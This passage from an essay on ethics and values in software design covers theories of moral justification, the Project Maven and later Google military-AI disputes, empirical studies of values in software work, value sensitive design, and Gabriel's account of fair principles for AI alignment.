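David Wong's later work offers the most promising account of reform. He thinks morality serves to promote cooperation and help individuals flourish, and that human nature limits which moralities can do this. Every adequate morality will include some form of reciprocity, for example, because people are partly self-interested and still have to cooperate. Several moralities can meet these requirements, and they often rank the same values differently. They might differ, for instance, on whether individual rights come before the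 good of the community.

On Wong's account, a reformer can be right when everyone around her is wrong, because a morality that her society accepts may fail to serve its purpose. Wong can say this only because he has given up the idea that acceptance is enough to make a morality right. He also needs to say whose flourishing counts. A slave society involves a lot of cooperation and may allow its masters to flourish, so a critic has to add that the slaves' flourishing counts too. Where human nature does not settle a question, Wong leaves the choice to each culture, so the difficulties about dissenters and overlapping groups return.

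### Judging values by norms that rest on values

People who distinguish ethics from values often use ethics to judge values. A designer might say that her company can pursue growth as long as it does not deceive anyone. If a colleague asks what is wrong with deception, she will probably say that people should be able to decide for themselves how to spend their money. She is then using another value, self-direction, to support the norm against deception. If the colleague asks why self-direction deserves more respect than growth, and she replies that moral norms protect it, her argument is circular.

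Critical morality is more general, but justifying it is still circular because the justification starts from value judgements. Hart says that anyone who asks for a justification of legal enforcement already accepts that human misery and the restriction of freedom are evils. Appealing to society's agreement is also circular, since it relies on a norm that people should follow what their society has agreed.

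The designer's first answer was not circular, though, because she judged growth by a norm that rests on self-direction, not on growth. Her reasoning becomes circular only if she must also defend self-direction using only the norms that depend on it. Most moral arguments at work never get that far, because the people involved share enough values to settle the matter. For example, a colleague who wants to hide the renewal price would probably be annoyed if his bank hid one from him.

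### Looking for a better foundation

Philosophers have tried to justify moral standards without relying on what a society accepts. One approach is to seek consistency among considered judgements, which people make when they are calm, well informed and have nothing to gain. Philosophers look for principles that explain these judgements, and when a principle and a judgement conflict, they revise whichever has less support. John Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium.

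Suppose the designer believes that hidden charges are wrong and that a company may do anything its terms of service allow. These beliefs conflict when she learns that a rival has disclosed its charge on page 40 of its terms, and she has to change one of them. She notices that the principle about terms appealed to her because she was imagining users who knew what they were agreeing to, so she limits it to terms that an ordinary user would see and understand. She used her belief about hidden charges to correct the principle, but another case could have led her to revise that belief instead. Every belief in this process is open to criticism, so norms and values can support each other without either having to come first.

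The weakness of this method is that a bad set of beliefs can also be consistent. Prinz thinks reason can show that two values conflict but not which one to drop. Still, a demand for consistency can make prejudice much harder to defend. Prinz asks why, if slaves' supposed inferiority justified slavery, people do not think it acceptable to enslave anyone with a low IQ. He uses the question to argue that slaveholders had different values, not just different factual beliefs. A slaveholder would also find the question hard to answer. He would be consistent if he were willing to enslave his own less intelligent relatives, but few would go that far.

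A second approach appeals to **agreement under fair conditions**. According to Gert and Gert, T. M. Scanlon takes morality to be a system of rules that nobody could reasonably reject if everyone wanted an informed and unforced general agreement. Rawls proposed that people choose principles of justice from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. Someone who might turn out to be a slave has a strong reason to reject slavery. Habermas's discourse principle takes a similar approach, but he wanted people to hold the discussion, not just imagine it.

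This approach explains why some actual agreements deserve respect and others do not. If a slave says he accepts his position because his master will beat him otherwise, his agreement is neither free nor fair. But the conditions "unforced", "informed" and "reasonable" already express a view about how people should treat one another. Someone who denies that slaves deserve a say will not accept them, so the procedure cannot prove to him that he is wrong. The approach also no longer appeals to what a *society* agrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks why only the members of one society should count if a standard needs the consent of reasonable and well-informed people, and the question has no obvious answer.

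A third possibility is that **some moral facts do not depend on agreement**. On this view, slavery was wrong before anyone objected to it, and the first person to object noticed something others had missed. This is the simplest explanation of how a reformer can be right. It also fits how many people argue about serious wrongs, since they treat their opponents as mistaken, not just different.

It is less clear how anyone finds these facts. Followers of Kant look to reason and followers of Aristotle to human nature, and they have not persuaded each other. Believers in moral facts often blame moral disagreements on factual errors, prejudice or self-interest, which is plausible for slavery but hard to show in general. Some take a more modest position. Philippa Foot thought it was objectively true that the Nazi attempt to exterminate the Jews was wrong, but allowed that other moral disputes might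 have no answer that holds for every society.

Of these approaches, checking considered judgements against each other is the most useful in practice, because the other two depend on it. People need judgements about fairness before they can set up a fair agreement, and they have no way to detect moral facts without weighing reasons. This does not settle what ultimately makes a standard right, but a society can be wrong under any of the three approaches, because its beliefs may conflict, it may have ignored people who had good reason to object, or it may have missed a moral fact.

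### What agreement can still tell people

The definition that Whittle and his colleagues use works well as a description. A company that knows what its society expects can often predict which decisions will lead to complaints, resignations or new laws, even if those expectations are foolish.

Agreement can also be evidence that a standard is justified, especially when people with different interests have thought about it and reached the same conclusion. Its strength as evidence depends on who took part and what they knew. Devlin's imaginary jury has an advantage over a show of hands, because one person who objects can force the other eleven to listen. But juries in the American slave states did not include slaves, so their unanimity was very weak evidence about slavery. People can also be wrong about whether those around them agree, as the survey in Riyadh showed.

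People may also read too much into a consensus. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that people are more likely to think a moral issue has an objective answer when they believe others agree about it. They may therefore feel sure of a popular standard without examining the reasons for it.

Suppose the photo-app company asks 100 users whether it may keep copies of pictures they have deleted, and 90 say they don't mind. The company has good evidence that most of its users will accept the policy. But some of the ten who object may have deleted their pictures to hide from a violent former partner. If so, the other 90 might well change their minds once they heard the reason. Even if they didn't, the company would still have to answer the objection.

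## What do ethics codes leave out of software work?

The photo-app company could consult a professional code before deciding whether to keep deleted pictures, but the code would cover only some of the reasons behind the decision. Managers may also want to impress investors, and developers may want an interesting project. In their 2019 paper, Winter and colleagues argue that studying only the ethics of computing misses such motives. They name achievement, prestige and wealth as values that have no clear ethical significance but still affect what people build. They want to find out which values already drive software development before anyone tries to build in better ones.

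### Two arguments in one letter

Their main example is the 2018 letter about Project Maven, which more than 3,100 Google employees had signed by early April, according to The Washington Times (2018). The employees wrote that Google could not "outsource the moral responsibility" for its technologies and warned that the plan would "irreparably damage Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent", as quoted in BGR's *Google Employees Urge The Company To Get Out Of The Business*.

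Winter and colleagues take the warning about the brand as evidence that the employees thought market value and public image were important to Google. The employees may not have cared much about the brand themselves and mentioned it because they thought the chief executive did. Either way, they expected a value outside ethics to affect his decision. But the argument about the brand depended partly on the moral argument, since military work would hardly put off job applicants unless many of them thought it was wrong.

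Google did not renew the contract, and it promised not to develop AI for weapons. It removed that promise from its website in February 2025. In April 2026, more than 560 employees asked the chief executive to refuse all classified military work (*Google staff urge chief executive to block US military AI use*, The Irish Times, 2026). They again gave both moral and commercial reasons, objecting to "inhumane or extremely harmful" uses of AI and warning of damage to Google's reputation and business.

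Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, reports that this time Google agreed to let the US military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms. The employees' commercial argument was probably weaker than in 2018, because a company has less to fear for its brand when its competitors do the same thing. Their moral argument was unaffected, because if helping with mass surveillance is wrong, it is still wrong when five other companies help too.

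Google's decision does not show which argument its leaders took more seriously. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened tech workers' influence and that Google had closed many internal mailing lists, making it harder to organise. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, defended the change of policy partly by arguing that American technology companies have a duty to help their country defend itself. Some of his staff still disagreed, and in October 2026 the research engineer Sofia Liguori resigned from DeepMind over its military contracts (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). Both sides appealed to moral duties, so the dispute was not simply one of ethics against profit, and it would be hard to settle by asking what society has agreed.

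### Matching a code to Schwartz's values

Winter and colleagues also compared values with a real code of ethics, which the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, was revising at the time. To find statements that software practitioners could rank, they first tried 57 from Schwartz's survey on two people, who found the task overwhelming and the wording too general for software work. Two researchers then matched the principles in the third draft of the new ACM code to the 19 values in Schwartz's revised model. They agreed on 80% of the matches and discussed the rest.

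For each value, they turned the most suitable principle into a statement beginning "It is important to me". The published list links ten of the 19 statements to the ACM code and two to an older code that ACM wrote with another professional society. The other seven have no counterpart in either:

| What is important to the practitioner | Schwartz's value |
|---|---|
| Enjoying the process of developing software | Hedonism |
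| Being free to take risks | Stimulation |
| Commercial success for the software | Power |
| Influence over the end user | Power |
| Respect for one's work | Face |
| Making one's own decisions | Self-direction |
| Not annoying or upsetting anyone at work | Conformity |

The values of hedonism, stimulation, power and face had no match in the code. Self-direction and conformity each had one statement with a match and one without.

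Most of these gaps are unsurprising. A professional body can require its members to tell the truth, but requiring them to enjoy themselves would be strange. The statement about not upsetting people is different, because most people think they owe their colleagues some consideration. So a value can be missing from a code and still matter morally.

Achievement fits the argument less well than prestige and wealth do. Winter and colleagues list it among the values without clear ethical import, but they also link it in a table to a principle about high-quality work. A profession has good reason to demand quality, since careless medical software can injure patients, but it has no similar reason to demand ambition.

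### Twelve practitioners and three profiles

Of the twelve practitioners in the grid exercise, eight worked in the public sector, two in private industry and two as freelancers. The grid ran from −3 to +3, and they could not give everything the top score. Interviews about their reasons lasted 45 to 90 minutes and produced almost 100,000 words.

Eight of the twelve fitted one of three statistical patterns.

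| Profile | People | Ranked higher than in the other profiles | Ranked lower than in the other profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsically driven altruist | 3 | The public good | Safety and well-being at work; respect for one's work |
| Autonomous, nonconforming risk-taker | 2 | Taking risks; influencing users; environmental issues; commercial success | Honesty and trustworthiness; high quality |
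| Extrinsically driven fun-lover | 3 | Enjoyment; respect for one's work; industry principles | Freedom of thought; the public good |

To Winter and colleagues, these profiles seem to support Schwartz's circle. The altruists fit it because they ranked the public good high and power low. The risk-takers fit less well because they ranked both commercial success and the environment relatively high, and these are on opposite sides of the circle. But only two people had that profile, so the combination may be a coincidence.

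The sample was meant to test the method, and the researchers warn against generalising from it to all software engineers. A third of the participants fitted no profile. Companies tended to suggest employees with a known interest in computing ethics, while people who would call themselves "just an engineer" were hard to reach. The study may therefore have missed many of the practitioners whose priorities are furthest from the ethics code.

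Each person also ranked their priorities for only one project. Sean, a senior engineer at a public media organisation, ranked the public good fairly low but said he cared about it much more outside work, so his ranking would be a poor description of his values in general.

### What is the public good?

In a comparison of drafts of its code, ACM (2017) calls the public good "the paramount consideration" when principles seem to conflict. The practitioners gave the public good almost every possible rank, from −2 to +3, and the interviews showed that they did not all understand it the same way.

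Jesse, a freelancer who fitted the altruist profile, asked who decides what the public good is. Richard, who worked in industry, said that people define the public good differently, but he ranked it at +2 by his own definition, which ruled out work on gambling. Ali, who worked for a public media organisation, also ranked it at +2. To him, the public good meant working hard and not wasting the money of the people who paid his salary. Mike, a university lecturer, also started from his duty to the people who funded him, but concluded that he should use their money in ways that benefited society. Sean thought that most software was neither for nor against the public good.

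Richard and Ali could make opposite decisions despite their matching scores of +2. If a public lottery asked them to build a betting app quickly and cheaply, Richard would probably object to the app itself, while Ali's idea of the public good would mainly require him to finish it without wasting money.

ACM deliberately leaves "public good" undefined, and Winter and colleagues conclude that a code is not enough unless teams discuss what its central terms mean. Researchers writing for bidt, a Bavarian institute that studies digital technology, point out that most codes also list values such as privacy and transparency without ranking them. Beyond a certain point, though, a design can provide more of one only by providing less of the other. For example, if the photo app tells the owner of a shared album who has looked at each picture, the owner learns more but the viewers lose some privacy.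 ACM accepts that its code is "not an algorithm for solving ethical problems", so the team still has to decide how much each value matters in that design.

### Where values and ethics overlap

Values and ethics were hard to separate in some of the interviews. Ali said that he was more motivated and produced better software when people respected his work, and he called this "where business and ethics overlap". The wish for respect belongs to "face", one of the four kinds of value with no match in the code. Nobody has a duty to want respect, but the wish could lead Ali to test a payment system more carefully, which he may well have a duty to do. It could also tempt another developer to hide an embarrassing mistake. Winter and colleagues conclude that the distinction between values and ethics is not always clear-cut. It is clearer if one judges the value separately from the actions it leads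 to.

The code also relies on values that are not inherently moral. Its principles match security, tradition and conformity as well as benevolence and universalism. Winter and colleagues explain that conformity is prominent in the code because it encourages people to follow good professional standards, but that in other settings it can limit independence and creativity. For example, a developer who follows every rule and instruction will encrypt her users' passwords, but she will also build a sign-up screen that hides the charge if told to.

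Other writers do not separate values from ethics. The introduction to the final code states that ACM (2018) "identifies who we are by what we value", which presents an ethics code as a statement of values. *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work* (2025) uses the single phrase "values and ethics work" for what people, often tech workers, do every day to address social values and ethics. The combined term suits that purpose because an engineer can argue for larger text without first deciding whether accessibility is a value or a moral demand. But it does not cover a developer who argues for a new programming language because it would be fun to learn.

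Developers now also write both kinds of consideration into instructions for AI coding agents, programs that write and change code with some independence. In *Operationalizing Ethics for AI Agents*, Treude, Baltes and Cheong (2026) inspected 25 projects with such instructions and chose six examples. In one, the developers turn a moral norm against discrimination into a test by telling the agent to check whether people with the same qualifications but different names get different outcomes. In another, they mostly express a preference about tone, telling the agent to avoid "moral lectures or unsolicited opinions".

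The six examples cannot show how common this practice is, because Treude and colleagues searched for files likely to mention ethics. They cite a larger study of 2,303 instruction files, which found mostly technical details and little about security. They also leave open whether agents reliably follow ethical instructions. Another project's request to "follow all guidelines for ethical AI" gives an agent much less to act on than the test with different names.

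### Which values software researchers study

Software researchers, like the writers of ethics codes, concentrate on a few values. *A Study on the Prevalence of Human Values in Software Engineering Publications* (Perera, Mougouei and colleagues, 2019) classified all 1,350 papers published in selected sections of two leading conferences and in two journals between 2015 and 2018. Two raters from a team of seven judged each paper by its title, abstract and keywords.

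A trial run had shown that almost any paper could count as "helpful", since a paper about testing, for example, helps testers. In the main study, a paper therefore counted only if its main contribution was to define, refine, measure, deliver or validate a value in software.

By this standard, 216 papers (16%) were directly relevant to values, 1,105 were not, and the raters could not agree on the other 29. They found no relevant papers for 35 of the 58 specific values in Schwartz's model. They agreed on a broad category for 195 of the relevant papers, and 80 of these concerned security. Benevolence and universalism came next, with 20% and 16%, and no papers fell under hedonism, stimulation or tradition.

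The absence of hedonism and stimulation supports the claim that researchers overlook some values that drive software work. But security probably dominates more because of demand than because of ethics, since customers want secure software whatever their moral views. Perera and colleagues note that specialist conferences might have given different results. Researchers who study how pleasant software is to use, for instance, may publish elsewhere.

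The raters sometimes departed from Schwartz's model. They put 12 papers on privacy under security, although Schwartz treats privacy as part of self-direction. An engineer may think of privacy as keeping intruders out of a database, while a user may care more about deciding who knows where she is. A company could keep her location data secure and still collect it without her permission.

### When is a "violation" a moral wrong?

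Other researchers have looked for values in the complaints of programmers and users. Krishtul, Shahin and colleagues (2022), in *Human Values Violations in Stack Overflow*, studied comments on a website where programmers answer one another's questions. Of 300 random comments, eight accused a post of violating one of Schwartz's values. The researchers then searched for comments with terms such as "moral" and "ethical", and found 315 such accusations in a random sample of 2,000 results. The first sample, at under 3%, gives a better idea of how common these accusations are than the second, at about 16%, because the search selected comments that were likely to contain them.

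Of the 315 comments, 270 concerned hedonism, and many were complaints about user experience. One commenter objected that a slider would not show the right day while the user moved it. Only 41 comments concerned benevolence, including one that called a programmer "unethical and irresponsible" for thinking that encryption cost too much. Krishtul and colleagues acknowledge that the hedonism complaints may simply concern technical requirements, and that some of their search terms favoured such complaints.

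Some programmers distinguished values from ethics themselves. One replied to a critic that "'Expensive' isn't 'unethical'". Most replies that addressed a critic's concern were more receptive, with 105 of 148 accepting it, explaining the context, offering an alternative or asking for more information. But the programmers edited only nine of the 313 criticised posts to reduce the problem.

Obie, Hussain and colleagues (2020), in *A First Look at Human Values-Violation in App Reviews*, examined 22,119 reviews of 12 popular apps. Their program flagged a review if at least 5% of its words were associated with a particular value and its tone was negative or neutral. It flagged 5,851 reviews, or 26.5%. In a test on 709 reviews that researchers had labelled by hand, 69% of the program's flags were correct, and it found 83% of the violations. If it made errors at the same rate in the full set, the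 corrected share would be about 22%:

5,851 × 0.69 ÷ 0.83 ≈ 4,864 reviews, and 4,864 ÷ 22,119 ≈ 22%

This correction brings the count closer to the researchers' own labels, but those labels do not separate moral complaints from others. Examples that Obie and colleagues give vary widely:

| Complaint | Value it supposedly violated | Is it a moral complaint? |
|---|---|---|
| A calendar app does not let the user choose colours for events | Choosing own goals | No, unless the company had promised the feature |
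| Tame parrots in a game make monster noises | Obedience | No |
| The dice in a Monopoly game seem biased | Social justice | Only if someone rigged them |
| A parking app charges for parking that never happened | Honesty | Yes, if the company knew or refused to refund the money |
| TikTok keeps videos online after users report them for racism and violence | Sense of belonging | Yes, if the reports were accurate |
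| A parking app finds no space near a hospital for a disabled driver | Helpfulness | It depends on what the company owes disabled users |

The name of the value is a poor guide to how serious the complaint is. The complaint about racism, classed under a sense of belonging, is far more serious than the one about dice, classed under social justice, even though social justice sounds weightier. Benevolence was the most common category largely because it included 1,667 reviews about helpfulness. Many of these reviewers meant only that an app was not useful, which has little to do with benevolence in Schwartz's sense.

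One way to identify a moral wrong is to ask whether the complaint would still be valid if the user did not care. Someone who is happy with grey calendar events loses nothing when the app offers no other colour, but a driver who never checks her bank statements has still lost money to a false charge. The test is less helpful for the disabled driver. He needs more than a convenience, but whether the company has wronged him depends on what it promised, what the law requires and how easily it could have included the hospital.

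Researchers can also start with a narrower list. *On the Violation of Honesty in Mobile Apps* (2022) trained programs to find only complaints about dishonesty, which are much easier to justify calling violations. Sorathiya and Ginde's review of 47 studies reduces ethical requirements to eight: privacy, security, accessibility, accountability, transparency, fairness, safety and social solidarity. A team that used only this list would be less likely to mistake a bug with parrots for a moral failure, but it could also overlook how dull or frustrating its app was.

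Because of this difference, a team should not rank every complaint by how many users make it. The program flagged 339 reviews about honesty, about a fifth as many as it flagged about helpfulness. False charges should not come last because of that count, since a company that has taken money it had no right to owes a refund even if only one user complains. Counting requests is reasonable when the company is deciding whether to build a feature such as coloured events.

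## Does the fact that people hold a value justify building it into software?

If users ask for coloured calendar events, a company needs little further reason to offer them. Design choices that affect people who didn't ask for them need more justification. A software team can't avoid these choices by ignoring values, since a program tends to serve some values better than others even if nobody on the team thought about them.

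### How software favours some values

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out this claim for computer ethics in 1998, and Brey (2009) defends it in *Values in Technology and Disclosive Computer Ethics*. He says a product embeds a value if it has a built-in tendency to help people realise that value. A product can also tend to harm a value. For example, software that leaks personal data harms privacy.

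One of his examples is a web browser that refuses cookies, the small files that let a website recognise a returning visitor. Such a browser enforces a norm that websites should not collect information about their users, and so promotes privacy. Suppose two browsers both let users accept or refuse cookies, but one accepts them by default and the other refuses them. Each has 1,000 users, 50 of whom change the setting. Websites can then use cookies to track 950 users of the first browser but only 50 of the second. A company could avoid a default by asking each new user to choose, but this would also favour one value over another, giving users more control and less convenience.

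Brey argues that a product can have built-in effects without having them in every use. He is replying to the common objection that products are neutral and that values lie in how people use them. Those who object can point out that a hammer can drive a nail, flatten dough or kill someone, and that it is hard to find one effect all these uses share. But a petrol car, for instance, has built-in effects even though someone can use it as a barricade. Manufacturers keep making cars because people drive them, and driving normally burns fuel, makes noise and pollutes the air. Similarly, a browser's cookie setting makes no difference to someone who only opens files on her own computer, but most people use browsers to visit websites, where the setting matters.

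The objection is partly right, because a product's effects also depend on its surroundings. Brey adapts an example from the political theorist Langdon Winner, in which a bridge over the main road to an island is 180 cm high, so cars fit under it but buses do not. If most black residents travel by bus and most white residents by car, the bridge keeps most black residents out while most white residents can reach the island easily. With lower buses, the bridge would not have this effect. But bus passengers cannot solve the problem by using the bridge differently, so the designer cannot leave the solution to them.

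Designers often cause such effects without meaning to. Brey describes work by Nissenbaum and the computer scientist Batya Friedman on how unfair bias gets into computer systems. A designer's prejudices may influence software that approves loans. A small screen may favour the transplant patients whose names appear first. A cash machine with long written instructions may work well until a bank installs it in a neighbourhood where most people cannot read. Whittle and colleagues add that Amazon's software for choosing which US postcodes got free same-day delivery was biased against minority neighbourhoods.

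### What deliberate promotion adds

According to Brey, designers who want to promote a value have to understand how values get into products and foresee reasonably well how people will use those products. He describes a 2002 project in which Friedman and two colleagues tried to improve informed consent in the Mozilla browser. They first worked out what consent requires, such as telling people about benefits and risks and letting them choose freely. They then compared existing browsers against these requirements and designed features to help users understand cookies and manage them with little distraction.

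A programmer who cared nothing about privacy might also have made a browser refuse cookies, perhaps because it was easier to build. But the Mozilla researchers stated their aim, so other people could check whether users understood cookies any better and ask whether the aim was worth pursuing. Once a team discovers that its default has an accidental effect, keeping the default is also a decision, and other people can question it in the same way.

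### Value sensitive design

The Mozilla project used value sensitive design, a method that Friedman and her colleagues have developed since the 1990s to account for human values throughout the design of technology. It combines conceptual, empirical and technical work. Designers identify the values at stake and the people a technology might affect, study how those people see and use it, and examine how its features help or hinder those values.

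The method covers indirect stakeholders, who are affected by a product without using it. In one project that Brey describes, Friedman and her colleagues studied a large screen for offices without a view. A camera outside sent it live pictures of a natural landscape, which the researchers hoped would improve workers' health, mood and creativity. The camera also filmed passers-by, and many of them felt that this violated their privacy, a problem the researchers would have missed if they had surveyed only the office workers. They concluded that anyone who developed the system further would have to solve this problem first.

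Friedman's definition of a value has changed. *Value Sensitive Design to Achieve the UN SDGs with AI* quotes an earlier version, "what a person or group of people consider important in life". In 2019, Friedman and David Hendry added "with a focus on ethics and morality", according to *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence*. The earlier definition fits novelty or wealth as well as it fits justice. The newer one emphasizes moral values, but a "focus" on ethics does not exclude other kinds.

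In practice, the method had focused on morally important values long before 2019. In 2003, Friedman and Peter Kahn listed examples of "human values with ethical import", including privacy, autonomy, trust, accountability and freedom from bias. They also listed calmness. Hardly anyone has a duty to provide calmness, though an app that sends alarming messages all night might wrong its users.

*Value-sensitive design and global digital health* criticizes some writers for counting morning tea and a walk in the woods as values. It recommends that designers first identify which values are moral ones, and treat others, such as user satisfaction, only as factors in a trade-off. This would help a team notice its obligations to people, but it is too restrictive as a rule about what to promote. A studio that makes a game about walking in the woods can reasonably make the pleasure of the walk its main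 aim, provided it also treats its players fairly.

### The missing premise

In *What Values in Design?*, Manders-Huits (2011) argues that designers cannot yet use value sensitive design to determine which values they ought to build in. She imagines a medical system that advises patients with aneurysms, which are dangerous bulges in blood vessels. Patients fill in a questionnaire online, but they do not know how the system produces its advice or what other treatments exist. If a survey found that many of them feared for their autonomy, they might have misunderstood the system or meant different things by "autonomy". Even if they were well informed and agreed on what the word meant, the survey would show only that they cared about autonomy, not whether designers ought to build it into the system.

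Her main charge is that the method risks committing the naturalistic fallacy, by which she means deriving what ought to be the case from what is the case. (The philosopher G. E. Moore, who coined the term, used it more narrowly for attempts to define goodness in terms of something else.) Applied to software, the faulty argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Most stakeholders hold a certain value.
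2. The team can design the software to promote that value.
3. Therefore, the team ought to design the software to promote that value.

The conclusion does not follow, because the premises describe what people care about and what the team can do, not what it should do. The simplest way to complete the argument is to add that a team ought to promote whatever most of its stakeholders value, but this premise is false. Suppose 80 of the 100 households on a street use a neighbourhood security app, say they value safety, and want their doorbell cameras to alert everyone to any unfamiliar face. Most alerts would be about couriers, cleaners and guests, and neighbours would be watching them wherever they went. The number of households in favour does not show that this treatment is acceptable.

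Counting the couriers as stakeholders would not fix the premise. There may be fewer of them than residents, and they might say they do not mind. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, gives several reasons not to take people's preferences as instructions for AI that also apply here. People sometimes want things that harm them, have preferences about how others should live, or want to see others suffer. People who have had few opportunities may also come to expect very little. A courier who has grown used to suspicion may not complain about the alerts, but that does not make them fair.

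A weaker and more plausible premise is that a team has *some* reason to promote what its stakeholders value, as long as this wrongs nobody and nothing more important counts against it. Coloured calendar events are easy to justify on this premise. However, the team also has to show that the feature wrongs nobody, which a survey of values cannot do. This need is especially clear for a team that follows Whittle and colleagues, who start from stakeholders' shared values but also say that values can be good or bad.

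It is less clear that Friedman's method commits the fallacy. In a passage Manders-Huits quotes, Friedman and her colleagues accept that "is" does not imply "ought", but then say that values depend on "the interests and desires of human beings within a cultural milieu". Manders-Huits thinks this reintroduces the mistake. But Brey points out that Friedman and Kahn also hold that moral values have standing whether or not a particular group upholds them. The method therefore does not have to treat a survey as decisive. Brey thinks its difficulty is what to do when stakeholders reject a moral value that the designers consider binding. He says that at least one stakeholder will often have an interest in the neglected value, as the couriers do, but that this does not solve the problem in principle.

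In *Eight grand challenges for value sensitive design from the 2016 Lorentz workshop*, Friedman, Harbers and colleagues (2021) also list framing and prioritising values among the problems in the method that still need work.

### Committing to an ethical theory

Manders-Huits wants designers to state which ethical theory they are using, and suggests adding a "values advocate" to the team to question its choices. In *Why value sensitive design needs ethical commitments*, Jacobs and Huldtgren (2018) agree that the method needs a theory, and ask what kind would suit designers. They think general principles, such as Kant's or the utilitarian principle of producing the most happiness, are often too abstract to settle a particular case. Comparing a new case with familiar ones is more concrete, but designers still need a principle to decide which similarities matter.

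Jacobs and Huldtgren therefore recommend a mid-level theory, a small group of principles for a particular field, such as those Tom Beauchamp and James Childress developed for medical ethics. A follower of Kant and a utilitarian may both accept respect for autonomy as a principle of medical research, though they would defend it differently. Designers then make the principle specific by saying who must do what, when and to whom. For the neighbourhood app, respect for autonomy might become "Do not store a visitor's face without the visitor's permission."

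*Parity and the Resolution of Value Conflicts in Design* describes Aimee van Wynsberghe's adaptation of the method for healthcare robots. Her version is based on attentiveness, responsibility, competence and responsiveness. It also considers the setting and the task, since lifting a patient raises different concerns from feeding one.

The drawback of this solution is that someone has to choose the moral theory and defend it. Jacobs and Huldtgren leave that choice to designers, and *Ethics and Values in Design* notes that they do not advance a particular theory. The company behind the neighbourhood app could choose one that ranks safety above everything else, while critics could choose one that puts privacy first. Jacobs and Huldtgren also acknowledge the criticism that people who share the same principles may rank them differently in a particular case.

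Still, critics can examine a stated principle. If the company says that safety always comes first, they can ask whether it would let couriers photograph residents for the couriers' safety. The company doesn't need a complete theory to answer, and it may find that it never believed the principle. The incomplete argument lacks a good reason, and a team can often find one without deciding whether Kant's moral theory is correct.

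### Starting from a list of universal values

A team might avoid choosing a theory by starting from values that people everywhere hold. Friedman and her colleagues have changed their position on whether values are universal. In 2003, she and Kahn took the middle position that some moral values are universal but take different forms in different cultures. By 2013, according to Jacobs and Huldtgren, she and her co-authors held that certain values are universal and that this can guide design. In their 2019 book, Friedman and Hendry said that the method gives no definitive answer to the question.

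Jacobs and Huldtgren report that Alan Borning and Michael Muller (2012) argued that the method does not have to take a position on whether universal values exist. Borning and Muller also objected to researchers who write in a "disembodied voice", as if their findings came from nowhere. Writing this way lets researchers claim more authority and impartiality than they have, because their own moral assumptions influence the work. A list of "human values" can have the same effect if readers do not learn who chose the items and why. Borning and Alina Huldtgren were both among Friedman's co-authors in 2013, so the criticism came partly from inside the project.

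Jacobs and Huldtgren point out that showing that people hold certain values does not show that they should hold them, so even a perfectly accurate list of people's values would not by itself justify building those values into software. If every society valued revenge, that alone would not give designers a good reason to help people take it.

People may also agree on a word but disagree about what it requires. Manders-Huits notes that any culture can endorse human dignity, but one may use it to demand equal treatment while another treats the dignity of women and men differently. Security, one of Schwartz's ten values, matters to people in most places, but that doesn't help us decide whether it is acceptable to track visitors on a street.

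Lists of values are more useful as reminders. *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence* says that Friedman and Hendry regard their own list as an incomplete starting point. A developer who reads "freedom from bias" on a list might check whether her app flags some visitors more often than others, even if she and her colleagues have no view on whether the value is universal.

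Brey proposes a list of values on the more modest basis that they are widely accepted in a society. They include justice, freedom, privacy and democracy, and Brey chooses them because criticism based on them is more likely to win support. Lucas Introna objects to choosing the values in advance and would rather uncover the hidden interests and values in a system without ranking them. Introna's approach may reveal interests or values that Brey's list leaves out, but a team that has uncovered them all still has to decide what to change.

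### Letting those affected decide

Another possibility is to let everyone the software affects decide together, as Habermas's discourse principle would require. *Refining Value Sensitive Design* proposes supplementing Friedman's method with this kind of procedural ethics, in which the way people reach a decision matters. Manders-Huits also thinks stakeholders should discuss their values instead of just filling in a survey, because people change their opinions when they learn more. A resident who hears what it is like to set off an alert at every door might stop wanting the feature.

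Discussion does not always produce agreement, and counting votes may not produce a consistent ranking. Suppose three people have to rank privacy, safety and ease of use for the neighbourhood app:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident | Safety | Ease of use | Privacy |
| Courier | Privacy | Safety | Ease of use |
| App designer | Ease of use | Privacy | Safety |

Two of the three rank safety above ease of use, two rank ease of use above privacy, and two rank privacy above safety. Whichever value the team puts first, a majority prefers another. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved a more general result. As Gabriel summarises it, any rule for turning individual rankings into a consistent group ranking must violate some very mild conditions of reasonableness. Voting can still be useful, but the outcome can depend on which rule the group uses, so somebody has to justify the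 rule.

It may also be hard to say who should vote. The app affects every courier who might visit the street, and most of them will never hear about the meeting. If only residents attend, the procedure may give the majority's wishes an authority they do not deserve.

### Principles that people with different values can accept

Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, asks which values AI systems should follow when people disagree about morality. He argues that AI cannot become ethical just by learning from what people do or believe, since people can be mistaken. He also opposes having designers find the true moral theory and program it into machines, because even if someone discovered it, many reasonable people would remain unconvinced, and building it into powerful technology would impose it on them. He concludes that the task is to find fair principles that people with different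 values can endorse, and discusses three ways to look for them.

One approach is to look for an **overlapping consensus**, in which people accept the same principle for different reasons. Gabriel's main example is human rights, which some people support because they consider life sacred and others because rights reduce suffering. Rights not to suffer violence have wide support but give AI designers limited guidance. Rights to goods such as health care would give them more guidance, but fewer people accept those rights. Gabriel also cites a study of 84 documents on AI ethics that converged on transparency, justice, non-maleficence, responsibility and privacy. The documents differed on what these principles meant, and many came from companies but few from Africa, South and Central America or Central Asia.

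Another approach is to use Rawls's **veil of ignorance**. Gabriel thinks that people who did not know their own beliefs or social position would probably want AI to be safe and, more tentatively, to remain open to human control. They might also insist that it benefit the worst-off. The test works well for the neighbourhood app, because someone who might be either a resident or a courier has reason to accept locks and cameras on private doors, but not alerts that follow couriers along the street.

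Gabriel's remaining option is to **combine people's views fairly**, by voting or public discussion. This method faces Arrow's problem, but he thinks it can give principles a legitimacy that a thought experiment cannot, because real people have endorsed them.

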